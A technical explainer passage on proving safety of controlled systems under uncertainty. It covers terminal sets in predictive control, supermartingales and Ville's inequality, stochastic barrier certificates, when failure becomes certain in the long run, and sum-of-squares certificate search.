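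Another approach uses a Koopman model, which describes the state with extra coordinates so that its motion follows simpler equations. *Bilinear Koopman-Based Robust Model Predictive Control for Unknown Nonlinear Systems* (2026) bases the terminal set on a resting point of the learned model, with enough room for the largest error that can persist there. If feedback removes 10 percent of the existing error at each step and model inaccuracy adds at most L, the error settles at no more than 10L. The resting point must satisfy the constraints with that margin. The extra coordinates can make terminal sets complicated. In *Tube MPC for Bilinear Koopman Models using Robust Control Contraction Metrics* (2026), the terminal sets for an example with a two-dimensional state needed more than 400 constraints.

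We can also start with a small terminal set and enlarge it using data. For linear systems with unknown parameters, *Robust MPC for Uncertain Linear Systems* (2025) proves that a terminal set learned this way is robustly invariant. *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics* (Frauenknecht, Kesper and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to dynamics modelled by a group of neural networks. Plans may pass only through regions where the networks largely agree. After each practice run, the terminal set expands to include the states along plans that safely reached it.

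They tested the filter on simulated systems with up to twelve state variables, including a drone, and it allowed fewer constraint violations than an earlier neural-network filter. But to make it practical, they simplified the tubes and approximated the terminal set from samples, and they acknowledge that the tested version no longer has the formal guarantee.

Terminal sets can also change while the system runs. If a pedestrian steps out between the car and the stop line, a plan that ends at the line is no longer safe. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026), a dissertation on robots in unknown and changing surroundings, explains that each new terminal set must be invariant and also compatible with the one before it, so that a plan made for the old set can still lead to a valid plan for the new one.

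### Noise without a bound

A tube requires a bound on the model error. Wabersich and Zeilinger's 2018 guarantee holds with probability p if, with probability at least p, the error stays within its bound for ever. This condition is reasonable when the uncertainty is about a fixed quantity, such as the car's mass, because if the true mass is within the engineer's estimated range today, it will still be within that range tomorrow.

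If the noise is instead drawn afresh at every step from a normal distribution, it has some chance of exceeding any fixed bound each time. As with the heater's relay, this constant risk per step accumulates, so the probability that the noise stays within the bound for ever is zero. A wider bound only increases the average time before the noise first exceeds it.

Stochastic versions of predictive control therefore usually give weaker guarantees. They limit the probability of a violation at each planned step, or over the whole plan, and then plan again. One large disturbance can put the system in a state with no valid plan, and the drop-and-append proof does not apply there.

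A learned filter can have a similar limitation even when the system has no noise. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) study filters that check a robot's actions using a learned summary of its camera images in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*. They use the drop-and-append argument to prove that a backup policy never leaves the set of states from which it can recover. A trained classifier determines when the robot's own policy acts instead. They calibrate the classifier on examples of unsafe actions so that the probability of leaving the recoverable set in one step is at most δ. Even if that bound applies at every step, the risks add up, so it does not guarantee safety indefinitely.

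## How does a supermartingale bound the probability of ever failing?

When noise is unbounded, an engineer can rarely prove that a system never fails, but can sometimes prove that its escape probability is at most, say, 1 percent. The engineer still checks single steps, but now assigns each state a number, higher where the danger is greater, and shows that this number does not rise on average from one step to the next.

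### A gambler's fortune

The idea comes from gambling. Mazliak and Shafer (2009), in *The Splendors and Miseries of Martingales*, find traces of it at the beginning of probability theory, which started as a study of games of chance.

Suppose a gambler has 10 coins and bets 4 on a fair coin toss. She ends up with either 14 or 6, with equal probability, so on average she has 10. This average is a *conditional expectation*, the probability-weighted average of a future value given everything known so far. If she wins, her expected fortune after the next fair bet is 14, because she now knows the result of the first toss.

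Write M₀, M₁, M₂ and so on for her fortune after each round. The fortune is a *martingale* if its expected next value, given the past, always equals its present value:

E[Mₙ₊₁ | M₀, …, Mₙ] = Mₙ.

A random process is a *supermartingale* if its expected next value is never above its present value. A gambler's fortune is a supermartingale if every bet is fair or unfavourable. On a roulette wheel with 37 numbers, for example, a bet on red wins with probability 18/37, so the gambler loses 1/37 of a coin on average for each coin staked. Changing her stakes in response to earlier results cannot make her fortune rise on average, because no individual bet has a positive expected gain.

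A supermartingale can still rise for a while, as when the gambler wins ten bets in a row, because the definition only limits the average of its possible next values.

### Ville's inequality

If the gambler cannot borrow, her fortune never drops below zero, and the probability that her 10 coins ever grow to 1,000 is at most 1 percent, however she bets and however long she plays. This follows from *Ville's inequality*: a non-negative supermartingale that starts at m has probability at most m/c of ever reaching c. *The extended Ville's inequality for nonintegrable nonnegative supermartingales* (2023) traces the inequality to Jean Ville's work of 1939. Statisticians also use it to test hypotheses while data are still arriving.

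Markov's inequality, an older result, gives the same bound for a single round. If a non-negative quantity has an average of m, the probability that it is at least c is at most m/c. So the probability that the gambler has at least 1,000 coins after round 500 is at most 1 percent. But adding these bounds over 100 rounds gives 100 percent, a useless bound. Ville's inequality covers every round at once. *Bits per Spike as a Betting Game* (2026) illustrates it with a very large number of players who each play for ever. Only a small fraction α of them would ever multiply their starting wealth by 1/α.

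The proof is short, and *SCARCE* (2026), a paper on estimating the probability of rare events, gives a version of it:

1. Make the gambler stop as soon as she has at least c coins, and keep what she has. Her stopped fortune is still a non-negative supermartingale, because it follows the original game until she stops and never changes afterwards.
2. Choose any number of rounds N. No round raises the average, so her expected stopped fortune after N rounds is at most m.
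3. If she reached c within N rounds, she still has at least c. Otherwise she has at least zero. Her expected stopped fortune is therefore at least c times the probability that she reached c within N rounds.
4. Combining steps 2 and 3, she reaches c within N rounds with probability at most m/c.
5. This bound is the same for every N. As N grows, the probability of reaching c within N rounds rises towards the probability of ever reaching it, which is therefore also at most m/c.

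The stop in step 1 prevents her from reaching 1,000 coins and then losing them before round N. Without it, we could not tell from her average fortune after round N whether she had ever reached 1,000 coins.

Step 3 relies on the fortune never being negative. Suppose a gambler has unlimited credit, so her fortune can fall below zero. She can bet 1 coin on a fair toss, then 2, then 4, doubling until she wins, which leaves her one coin ahead. If she starts with 10 coins, she eventually reaches 11 with probability 1, whereas the bound from Ville's inequality would be 10/11.

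If the gambler can borrow up to a fixed limit L, Ville's inequality still applies after we add L to every value. Her probability of ever reaching c coins from a start of m is then at most (m + L)/(c + L). If she starts with 10 coins and can borrow 90, she reaches 1,000 with probability at most 100/1,090, about 9 percent. *A Generalisation of Ville's Inequality to Monotonic Lower Bounds and Thresholds* (2025) covers credit limits that grow over time. For a fixed target, its bound rises to 1 if the credit grows without end.

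The same paper proves that nobody can improve the bound without knowing more about the game, because some martingale always attains it. For example, the gambler without credit can attain it by betting all 10 coins once, at a 1 percent chance of being paid 1,000 and otherwise nothing.

### From a fortune to a certificate

To use the inequality for safety, we replace the gambler's fortune with a function V of the system's state. V is a certificate if, for two positive numbers a and b with a < b, it meets four conditions:

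- V is zero or more at every state.
- V is at most a at every starting state.
- V is at least b at every unsafe state.
- From every safe state, the expected value of V after one step is no higher than its present value.

If we stop a trajectory when it enters an unsafe state, the values of V along it form a non-negative supermartingale that starts at or below a. V must reach b for the system to fail, so by Ville's inequality the escape probability is at most a/b. The conditions don't involve a time horizon T, so this is an indefinite-horizon guarantee.

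The barrier certificates of Prajna and Jadbabaie required that B never rise through zero under any disturbance in the assumed range. Here V may rise in some runs, even up to b, as long as it does not increase on average at each step. *Some Basic Ideas in Stochastic Stability* (Kushner, 1974) compares the two cases. Without noise, if V never increases at states where it is at most λ, a trajectory that starts among those states never leaves them. With noise, some trajectories may leave, but one that starts at x stays with probability at least 1 − V(x)/λ. The condition that V not increase on average has to hold only at states where V is below λ, because the proof uses the process only up to the time V reaches λ.

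If the starting state is random, the average of V over the possible starts replaces a. A few very large values can make that average misleadingly high. For example, if V is 50b at 1 percent of the starts and 0.001b at the rest, the average is about 0.5b, which gives a bound of about 50 percent. *The extended Ville's inequality* proves that we can count every value above b as b when we take the average, which lowers the bound to about 1.1 percent.

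### A chain of six states

Suppose the state is the number of unresolved faults in a machine. At each step, a new fault appears with probability 1/4, or a repair removes one with probability 3/4. The machine starts with one fault. If it reaches zero faults, it shuts down safely and stays off. If it reaches five, it breaks, which is the only unsafe state.

We can try a certificate of the form V(x) = rˣ, where x is the number of faults. Its average after one step equals its present value if r/4 + 3/(4r) = 1, which has the solutions r = 1 and r = 3. With r = 1, V is constant and gives only the trivial bound of 100 percent, so we use r = 3, which gives V(x) = 3ˣ.

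| Faults x | V(x) = 3ˣ | Expected V after one step | Bound on the probability of ever breaking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | ¼ × 9 + ¾ × 1 = 3 | 3/243 = 1.2% |
| 2 | 9 | ¼ × 27 + ¾ × 3 = 9 | 9/243 = 3.7% |
| 3 | 27 | ¼ × 81 + ¾ × 9 = 27 | 27/243 = 11.1% |
| 4 | 81 | ¼ × 243 + ¾ × 27 = 81 | 81/243 = 33.3% |

V is a martingale until the machine stops. At zero faults the machine stays where it is, so V stays at 1. The four sums in the table, with V(1) = 3 and V(5) = 243, prove that the probability of the machine ever breaking is at most 3/243, about 1.2 percent.

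We can compare this bound with a direct count of the ways to fail. The quickest is four new faults in a row, with probability (1/4)⁴, or 0.39 percent. Three longer routes take six steps, and they bring the probability of failing within six steps to 0.61 percent. There are more routes of eight steps, still more of ten, and so on without end. The total keeps growing with the horizon, but the certificate shows that it never exceeds 1.2 percent. The true total is somewhat lower because V is still 1 at the safe stop, where failure is no longer possible.

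The table also gives bounds for a machine that is already running. If it has three faults now, the probability that it ever breaks is at most 11.1 percent, whatever happened before. The bound at the start is lower, at 1.2 percent, because few runs ever get to three faults.

### From stochastic stability to barrier certificates

Harold Kushner brought this argument into control theory in the 1960s. To prove that a system without noise settles down, engineers already used a *Lyapunov function*, a quantity such as energy that decreases along every trajectory. In *Stochastic Stability and the Design of Feedback Controls*, Kushner used functions V that decrease only on average, and bounded the probability that V ever reaches λ by V(x)/λ. He noted that the bound follows from applying the supermartingale inequality to the stopped process.

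Kushner also showed that if Vⁿ does not rise on average for some power n above 1, the bound improves from V(x)/λ to (V(x)/λ)ⁿ. His 1974 paper illustrates this with a feedback controller that measures a deviation at irregular intervals, so that each step multiplies the deviation by a random factor. Suppose the factor is 0.5 or 1.2 with equal probability. It averages 0.85, which is below 1, so the deviation itself is a certificate, and the probability that it ever grows tenfold is at most 1/10. The cube of the factor averages about 0.93, so the cube of the deviation is also a certificate and lowers the bound to 1/1,000. The fourth power of the factor averages about 1.07, so the deviation's fourth power is not a certificate.

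He also used the powers of V to design policies. The designer picks an acceptable probability of a large deviation, works out which power of V would prove that bound, and then finds the smallest control action for which that power does not rise on average.

About forty years later, Stephen Prajna, Ali Jadbabaie and George Pappas used the inequality to bound the probability that a system ever enters a given unsafe set. Prajna (2005), in *Optimization-Based Methods for Nonlinear and Hybrid Systems Verification*, turned to probabilities because a worst-case analysis of a system with unbounded noise tends to conclude that the system is unsafe. His *stochastic barrier certificate* is the function V above with b set to 1, so the bound on the escape probability is a. He describes the approach as the first computational method to give a verifiable upper bound on this probability for a large class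 of noisy systems. *A Framework for Worst-Case and Stochastic Safety Verification Using Barrier Certificates* (Prajna, Jadbabaie and Pappas, 2007) presents the worst-case and stochastic versions together.

### Continuous time

Prajna's systems move continuously. Their state changes according to

dx = f(x) dt + g(x) dw,

where f is the steady drift and dw is a small random push, which g makes stronger or weaker. The condition on the average after one step becomes a condition on the expected rate of change of V, which mathematicians call the *generator* applied to V. For a state with one coordinate, it is

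f V′ + ½ g² V″ ≤ 0,

where V′ is the slope of V and V″ its curvature. Without noise, only f V′ remains, which is the ordinary rate of change from the earlier barrier certificates. The curvature matters because random pushes go both ways equally often, and where V curves upwards, a push towards danger raises V by more than an equal push away from danger lowers it.

Suppose a point drifts at half a metre per second away from an unsafe region that begins at x = 5, so that f = −½, while random noise of strength g = 1 also moves it. The first and second derivatives of V = eˣ both equal eˣ, so the expected rate of change of V is −½eˣ + ½eˣ = 0. A point that starts at x = 1 therefore has a probability of at most V(1)/V(5) = e/e⁵, about 1.8 percent, of ever reaching 5. If the drift is twice as fast, the same calculation with V = e²ˣ gives a bound of about 0.03 percent.

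Prajna extends the condition to systems that also switch between modes at random times, such as a machine whose parts can break. Each mode has its own function, and the expected rate of change of V includes an extra term equal to the switching rate times the average change in V at a switch.

His guarantee applies only within a bounded region of states, and the proof freezes any trajectory that leaves this region. A frozen trajectory counts as safe unless it has already entered the unsafe set, even if the real system would later fail outside the region. To cover all future time, an engineer must show that the system cannot leave the region, or count leaving it as a failure.

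According to *On the Construction of Barrier Certificates* (Chen, Li and Yin, 2025), barrier certificates for noisy systems first covered an infinite horizon, and researchers later extended them to finite horizons because most practical systems can hardly achieve safety without a time limit. Steinhardt and Tedrake, for example, compute bounds over a finite time for robots with continuous states.

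In a simple finite-horizon version, V may rise by a small amount β per step on average. With b = 1, the probability of failing within T steps is at most V(x) + βT, which is independent of T only if β = 0. If V starts at 0.01 and β is one in a million, the bound is 2 percent after 10,000 steps and reaches 100 percent after 990,000.

### Proving arrival at a goal

Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees*, define a certificate that proves arrival at a goal as well as safety on the way. They call it a *reach-avoid supermartingale*. For a required probability p below 1, it must satisfy these conditions:

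- V is zero or more at every state.
- V is at most 1 at every starting state.
- V is at least 1/(1 − p) at every unsafe state.
- Until the system reaches the goal or V reaches 1/(1 − p), V falls on average by at least ε per step, for some fixed ε above zero.

With probability at least p, the system then reaches the goal without first entering an unsafe state. Ville's inequality, with a = 1 and b = 1/(1 − p), bounds the probability that V ever reaches the unsafe level b by a/b = 1 − p. V starts at 1 or below, falls by at least ε per step on average until the process stops, and cannot become negative. The expected number of steps before stopping is therefore at most 1/ε, so the process stops with probability 1. It stops either because V has reached the unsafe level, which happens with probability at most 1 − p, or because the system has reached the goal.

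V = 3ˣ does not prove that the machine with faults reaches zero, because it stays level on average instead of falling by at least ε per step. But the number of faults, x, falls by ½ per step on average, so 3ˣ + x does too. This sum is 4 at the start and 248 at five faults. Dividing it by 4 gives a reach-avoid supermartingale, which proves that the machine reaches its safe stop with probability at least 1 − 4/248, or 98.4 percent, and that a run lasts at most eight steps on average. The bound on the probability of failure is slightly weaker than before, at 1.6 percent instead of 1.2.

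Žikelić and colleagues trained neural networks to serve as policies and certificates for three simulated tasks, then verified the certificates. The table gives the highest probability of safe arrival they could prove, alongside the result from an older kind of certificate. The older kind proves arrival while ignoring safety, and its values at the unsafe states then give a safety bound.

| Task | Reach-avoid supermartingale | Older certificate |
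|---|---|---|
| Two-dimensional linear system | 93.3% | 83.4% |
| Inverted pendulum | 92.1% | 47.9% |
| Steering past two obstacles | 90.4% | No result |

These percentages are proved lower bounds, so the policies may succeed more often. Still, a regulator would want a much stronger guarantee for an aircraft than a proof that allows failure in about one run in ten.

A reach-avoid supermartingale suits a task that eventually ends, even at an unknown time, such as a robot delivering coffee. It does not work for a system that must run forever without a goal, because a non-negative quantity cannot keep falling by a fixed average amount ε. For such a system, ε must be zero. Žikelić and colleagues note that with no goal and ε = 0, their certificate reduces to a stochastic barrier certificate.

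### Why the function alone proves nothing

V is a function that gives each state a number, whereas a supermartingale is a random process over time. Engineers often call V a supermartingale, but Neustroev (2026) argues in *The Treachery of Certificates* that this confuses the two. To get a supermartingale from V, we must also specify the system's dynamics, the information available at each moment and a rule for when to stop.

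Whether a function is a supermartingale depends on the system's dynamics. In the machine with faults, if new faults appear with probability 0.3 instead of 0.25, the expected value of 3ˣ rises by 13 percent per step, so 3ˣ is no longer a supermartingale and cannot be used to bound the probability of failure.

We stop the process when the system reaches its goal because the conditions on V don't cover what happens afterward. Suppose a repair job ends when the machine has zero faults, and the machine then goes back to work and soon has one fault again. V rises from 1 to 3 with certainty, so its values over the machine's whole life are not a supermartingale. If we stop the process at the end of the job, the values do form a supermartingale. The 1.2 percent bound therefore covers one repair job, and a machine that goes through endlessly many will eventually break.

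Neustroev adds that the same V can be used with several valid stopping rules. We may stop when V reaches b, or only when the system enters an unsafe state. These moments can differ because V may also be at least b at some safe states. Both rules give the bound a/b, but they define different processes, and V does not determine which rule to use.

Information matters because the average of V must not rise given everything that has happened so far. Suppose the machine's faults have a common cause, which is present with probability 1/4. If it is present, every step adds a fault, and if it is absent, every step removes one. Judged from the start, each step until the process can first stop still adds a fault with probability 1/4, as before. Yet the machine now breaks with probability 25 percent, about twenty times the bound of 1.2 percent. The bound no longer holds because the number of faults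 is not a complete state. If we add the common cause to the state, the check fails, because V triples at every step when the cause is present.

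## When is failure certain in the long run?

The bound on the faulty machine's probability of breaking had no time limit because the machine switched off for good at zero faults. If it stays in service instead, it will eventually break with probability 1. With zero faults, it now stays at zero with probability 3/4 and develops a new fault with probability 1/4. As before, from one to four faults it gains a fault with probability 1/4 and loses one with probability 3/4, and at five it breaks.

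### Small risks that never stop

From zero faults, the machine breaks within five steps if five new faults appear in a row, which has probability (1/4)⁵, or 1 in 1,024. From any other safe state, it takes fewer new faults to break the machine, so the risk over five steps is at least as high. The machine therefore survives its first five steps with probability at most 1,023/1,024. If it survives, it is in some safe state, and the same bound applies to the next five steps. It survives k blocks of five steps with probability at most (1,023/1,024)ᵏ, which tends to zero as k grows.

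The argument works for any system that has probability at least q of escaping within m steps, with the same m and q > 0 for every safe state. The chance of surviving k blocks of m steps is then at most (1 − q)ᵏ. Tkachev and Abate prove this for systems with a continuum of states in *Characterization and computation of infinite-horizon specifications over Markov processes* (2012).

Failure is eventually certain here because the risk per step has a lower limit above zero, whereas the heater's relay might never have failed because its risk had only an upper limit.

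The argument's upper bound on the average time to failure, m/q = 5,120 steps, is crude, but we can calculate the exact average. Let D be the average number of steps the machine takes to go from x faults to x + 1, and D′ the average number it takes to go from x − 1 to x. With probability 3/4, the machine's first step from x is a repair, and it then needs another D′ + D steps on average to reach x + 1. So D = 1 + ¾(D′ + D), which gives D = 4 + 3D′. Going from zero faults to one takes 4 steps on average, and each further fault takes 16, 52, 160 and 484 steps in turn. A machine that starts with one fault therefore lasts 16 + 52 + 160 + 484 = 712 steps on average.

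No certificate of the earlier kind exists for this machine. At zero faults, the average of V after one step is ¾V(0) + ¼V(1), which is at most V(0) only if V(1) ≤ V(0). At one fault we need ¾V(0) + ¼V(2) ≤ V(1), and because V(0) is at least V(1), this implies V(2) ≤ V(1). The same argument at two, three and four faults gives V(5) ≤ V(1), so the bound V(1)/V(5) is at least 100 percent for every choice of V.

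### Noise without a bound

The same argument applies to a bounded safe set with normally distributed (Gaussian) noise. For example, a drone might have to hover within one metre of a mark, measured along a line. Once a second, an ideal controller puts it exactly back on the mark, and a gust then shifts it by a random distance with mean zero and a standard deviation of 20 centimetres. The drone leaves the safe set if the shift exceeds five standard deviations, which has probability about 1 in 1.7 million. No policy can do better, because any other position is closer to one of the limits. The drone therefore fails after about 20 days on average, and it fails eventually with probability 1.

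Failure can be certain and still be very far away. If the gusts have a standard deviation of 10 centimetres, the limit is ten standard deviations away, and the average time to failure is about two million billion years. That figure is unreliable, because nobody could check that wind follows a normal distribution so far from its mean. But it shows that an engineer may learn very little about the next fifty years from knowing that a system is certain to fail eventually.

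### A refuted claim of certain safety

The drone's controller acts once a second. A controller that reacts continuously might seem able to cancel every disturbance before it grows. *Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems* (2020) takes the condition ḣ ≥ −h from systems without noise and replaces the rate of change of h with its expected rate of change. According to its theorem, if the actions always meet this new condition, the system stays safe for all time with probability 1.

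*Almost-Sure Safety Guarantees of Stochastic Zero-Control Barrier Functions Do Not Hold* (So, Clark and Fan, 2023) refutes the theorem with a simple example. (Andrew Clark also wrote the original paper.) A point moves by pure noise, with no drift and no control, and the safe set is x ≥ 0. If h = x, the expected rate of change of h is zero, which is above −h wherever h is positive, so the condition holds. But if the point starts at x = 1 and the noise has strength 1, it crosses zero within one second with probability 32 percent and within 100 seconds with probability 92 percent. The probability that it stays safe forever is 0, whereas the theorem gives 1.

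The mistake was in the proof's induction. The proof cut time into intervals that ended whenever h crossed a chosen level, and showed that if an inequality held on one interval, it held on the next. This covers all future time only if the intervals do. When a point driven by pure noise first touches a level, it crosses that level infinitely often in the instant that follows. All the intervals after the first therefore have length zero, and the induction never gets past that instant. Five later papers cited by So and colleagues relied on the theorem.

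The original paper has a second kind of barrier function, B, which grows to infinity at the boundary, such as B = 1/h. Although So and colleagues could not confirm the original proof for this kind, they give a new proof that it guarantees safety with probability 1. The guarantee requires the push away from the boundary to grow without limit as the system approaches it.

Even a push that grows without limit near the boundary may not keep the system from reaching it. Suppose the noise in h has strength 1 and the push at distance h is γ/hᵖ, for positive constants γ and p. If p is below 1, the system reaches the boundary with positive probability, so a push of 1/√h is not enough. If p = 1, the system never reaches the boundary when γ is at least ½. If p is above 1, it never reaches the boundary for any positive γ. With p = 1 and γ = ½, the push is 5 at a distance of 0.1 and 500 at a distance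 of 0.001.

*Safety-Critical Control of Stochastic Systems using Stochastic Control Barrier Functions* (2021) likewise finds that the control must be unbounded at the boundary, which no motor can achieve. If the control is bounded, the noise has some chance of overpowering it, and the block argument applies again when the safe set is bounded and the noise is steady.

### Letting the certificate rise

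The usual response is to use the finite-horizon certificate from the previous section, with V at least 1 at every unsafe state. If V rises by at most c per step on average, the probability of failing within T steps is at most V(start) + cT. The proof is the same as for Ville's inequality, except that the average of the stopped process can rise by up to c at each step.

For the machine that stays in service, we can use V = (3ˣ − 1)/242, which is 0 at zero faults and 1 at five. From one to four faults, the average of V does not change in a step, just as with 3ˣ. At zero faults, V rises from 0 to an average of ¼ × 2/242, so c = 0.5/242. If the machine starts with one fault, V starts at 2/242, and the bound for 100 steps is 2/242 + 100c = 52/242, about 21.5 percent.

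This bound grows in a straight line and reaches 100 percent at 480 steps. The true probability of failure cannot grow like that, because only a machine that is still working can fail. Cosner, Culbertson and colleagues, in *Robust Safety under Stochastic Uncertainty with Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions*, take this into account with a theorem adapted from Kushner's work of the 1960s. Suppose h is at most M, and each step keeps at least a fraction α of h on average. The probability that h falls below zero within T steps is then at most 1 − (h(start)/M) αᵀ. For the machine we can take h = 1 − V, M = 1 and α = 483/484. (h is zero when the machine breaks, but the bound covers that case too.)

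| Steps T | V(start) + cT | 1 − h(start) αᵀ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| 100 | 21.5% | 19.4% |
| 480 | 100% | 63.3% |
| 1,000 | No useful bound | 87.5% |

Both bounds depend on T, so they again require a time horizon. But the certificate also limits the failure rate to at most 1 in 484 per step, regardless of T. Someone still has to decide what rate is acceptable, but a manufacturer can no longer make the machine look safer by quoting a shorter period.

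Most methods for unbounded noise rely on this kind of guarantee. Steinhardt and Tedrake, in *Finite-time Regional Verification of Stochastic Nonlinear Systems*, call a function V with such a permitted rise a *c-martingale*. They use a computer to search for suitable functions among exponentials of quadratic expressions, which grow fast enough towards the boundary to give strong bounds under Gaussian noise. In one example, a controller balances a pendulum upright, with a control step every hundredth of a second. They proved that from a fairly large region around the upright position, the probability of tilting more than 30 degrees within an hour, or 360,000 steps, is below 1 in 1,000. For a start exactly upright, their bound is proportional to time, so a bound of 1 in 1,000 per hour would reach 1, and therefore be useless, after 1,000 hours, or about six weeks.

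Cosner and colleagues wanted bounds for controllers that choose each action while the robot runs. They point out that c-martingales are a poor fit for these controllers, because the usual barrier condition lets h shrink by a fraction of its value rather than by a fixed amount. They tested their version on a simulated four-legged robot walking along a narrow path, where the noise represented the difference between a simple and a detailed model of the robot.

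In *Probabilistic Control Barrier Functions*, Mestres, Werner and colleagues (2025) require that at every safe state the controller has an action for which h(next state) ≥ αh(present state) with probability at least 1 − δ. As with the heater's relay, the system then stays safe for H steps with probability at least (1 − δ)ᴴ, so guaranteeing a 99 percent chance of staying safe for 1,000 steps requires a δ of about 1 in 100,000.

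An engineer rarely knows the noise well enough to verify such a small δ directly, so Mestres and colleagues give conditions that require less information. One uses only the mean and variance of the margin h(next state) − αh(present state). The mean must be at least √((1 − δ)/δ) standard deviations above zero, which is about 316 standard deviations for δ = 1 in 100,000. If the engineer knew that the margin followed a normal distribution, about 4.3 would be enough. Without that knowledge, the required number of standard deviations grows roughly with the square root of the horizon, so it is ten times as large for a hundred times as many steps. Other conditions use samples of the noise, and their guarantees hold only with high confidence. The team tested the controllers in simulation and on a real four-legged robot.

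### What makes an endless bound possible

Tkachev and Abate give an exact answer for closed and bounded safe sets, provided that the rules of motion do not change with time and the probabilities for the next state vary continuously with the present one. They call a set *absorbing* if the system, once inside, stays there with probability 1, which is the probabilistic version of an invariant set. If the safe set contains an absorbing set, the system stays safe for ever with probability 1 from any state in that absorbing set. If not, the probability of staying safe for ever is zero from every state. The best starting state therefore gives a probability of either 0 or 1, never a value in between.

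*Quantitative model-checking of controlled discrete-time Markov processes* (2014) reaches a similar conclusion for systems whose policy has not yet been chosen. A policy can keep such a system in a set forever with positive probability only if the set contains an "attractor".

An absorbing set can exist if the noise has a small enough bound. If no gust moves the drone by more than one metre, the controller that returns it to the mark each second keeps it safe for ever. But if gusts are equally likely to move the drone by any distance up to 1.2 metres either way, each gust has a one-in-six chance of pushing even a perfectly centred drone out of the safe set, and failure is again certain in the long run. Wu and colleagues prove that when the noise is bounded, the safe set is closed and bounded, and the dynamics are continuous, some state has a positive chance of staying safe for ever if and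 only if the safe set contains a robustly invariant set. Their theorem also assumes that every disturbance within the stated range can occur, at least approximately.

It is hard to tell from data whether noise has such a bound. Suppose gusts follow either a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 20 centimetres or the same distribution cut off at one metre. Even if there were no cut-off, an engineer would have only about a 6 percent chance of seeing a gust over one metre in 100,000 measurements. Yet the drone is safe for ever with the cut-off and certain to fail without it. A guarantee without a time limit therefore depends on a physical reason for the cut-off, such as a hangar that keeps the wind out.

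Even when noise is unbounded, a system can avoid certain failure if it can reach a safe stop. If the drone lands after 20 seconds of hovering and stays safe on the ground, its risk of ever failing is at most 20 times 1 in 1.7 million, or about 0.001 percent. Wu and colleagues apply the same idea more generally. Their method computes a robustly invariant set and then shows that the system reaches it within K steps, with a risk of at most ε at each step. The probability of staying safe for ever is then at least (1 − ε)ᴷ, which is 98 percent for ε = 0.001 and K = 20.

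A finite sample of the noise is enough for this, because the data need to cover only the period until the system reaches the invariant set. For a certificate with ten adjustable numbers, ε = 0.001 and a one-in-a-million chance of a misleading sample, their formula requires about 47,600 measurements. The engineer must already know the dynamics and the range of the noise.

As the machine's repair jobs showed, a stop gives a bound with no time limit only if it is permanent. Each job ends in a breakdown with probability 1/121, so a machine that stays in service lasts for 121 jobs on average. Those jobs take 232 steps in total, and the machine waits 4 steps at zero faults between jobs. If it instead left zero faults with probability only 1 in 1,000 per step, the waits would average 1,000 steps and the machine would last about 120,000 steps, but it would still be certain to break. The drone has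 the same problem if it takes off again every morning.

The remaining possibility is that the risk per step falls fast enough for its sum over all time to be finite. The c-martingale bound covers this case because c may differ from step to step, and the sum of the c values then replaces cT. Suppose that with better maintenance, the machine's chance of developing a fault when it has none falls to 1/(4n²) at step n. V then rises on average by at most 0.5/(242n²) at that step. The sum of 1/n² over all n is about 1.64, so the average rises add up to at most 0.82/242, and the probability that the machine ever breaks is at most (2 + 0.82)/242, or 1.2 percent.

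A risk that tends to zero may not be enough to prevent eventual failure. If the chance of a new fault when the machine has none falls only as 1/(4n), the sum of these chances grows without limit, and new repair jobs keep starting forever. The machine is then certain to break, though probably only after more than 10¹⁰⁰ steps.

Risk can also fall without maintenance because of how the system moves. In the previous section, a point that drifted away from an unsafe region at x = 5 had at most a 1.8 percent chance of ever entering it, despite Gaussian noise. The safe set was unbounded on the other side, so the point could keep moving away. In a bounded set, risk can fall because the noise fades. Kushner's controller multiplied a deviation by a random factor at each step, so the disturbances shrank along with the deviation. Steinhardt and Tedrake note that for a sufficiently smooth system, no supermartingale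 certificate exists unless the noise vanishes near the point where the system settles.

A constant extra risk at each step, however small, invalidates any of these infinite-time bounds. Tkachev and Abate take a system that can stay safe forever and add a small fixed probability, at every step, of a random jump that may land outside the safe set. The new system is almost identical to the old one over a single step, but its probability of staying safe forever is zero from every state. An error in the world model can leave such a risk undetected.

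## How are certificates found and checked?

We found the certificates so far with a little algebra. For the faulty machine, we guessed the form V(x) = rˣ and solved for r. When a system has several continuous state variables, a computer usually has to search for a certificate, and it must then check the certificate at every relevant state.

The search can rely on guesswork, because the check rejects wrong candidates. For example, *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (Abate, 2025) describes training neural networks on samples of the system's behaviour and then checking them against the full world model.

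Instead of finding a certificate, engineers can approximate the system with a finite-state model and calculate that model's probability of failure. But Žikelić and colleagues point out that the approximation error accumulates with every step, so the model has to grow with the time horizon. This mostly limits the approach to fixed horizons.

### Sums of squares

Most conditions on a certificate require an expression to be non-negative at many states. If the expression is a polynomial, we can prove this by writing it as a sum of squares, because a square is never negative.

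Suppose two state variables follow

ẋ = −x + 4y and ẏ = −y.

Both start between −1 and 1, and every state with x ≥ 3 is unsafe. We try B = x² + cy², with c still unknown, and want B never to increase. Its rate of change satisfies

−Ḃ = 2x² − 8xy + 2cy² = 2(x − 2y)² + (2c − 8)y².

This is a sum of squares exactly when c ≥ 4. With c = 4, B is at most 5 at the start and never increases, and it is at least 9 wherever x ≥ 3. The system is therefore safe forever, and B − 7 is a barrier certificate. The more obvious choice, c = 1, fails because x² + y² increases at x = y = 1.

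A computer does this with a matrix that has one row and one column for each basic term, here x and y. The matrix for −Ḃ has rows (2, −4) and (−4, 2c), and −Ḃ is a sum of squares exactly when this matrix has no negative eigenvalue. For polynomials of higher degree, several matrices can represent the same polynomial, and only one of them needs to have no negative eigenvalue. Searching for the matrix and the unknown coefficients together is a *semidefinite program*, a type of convex optimisation problem. If a polynomial p has to be non-negative only where another polynomial g is non-negative, the computer can look for a sum of squares σ such that p − σg is also a sum of squares.

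For a polynomial of degree 2d in n variables, the matrix can need (n + d)!/(n! d!) rows, one for each possible term of degree up to d, so it grows quickly with n and d.

| State variables | Rows for degree 4 | Rows for degree 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 15 |
| 10 | 66 | 1,001 |
| 50 | 1,326 | 316,251 |

The largest of these matrices has about 50 billion distinct entries. The search can also miss a valid certificate, because some polynomials are non-negative everywhere without being sums of squares. In its basic form, the method applies only if the world model and the policy are polynomials, which excludes most neural-network policies.

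### The learner and the verifier

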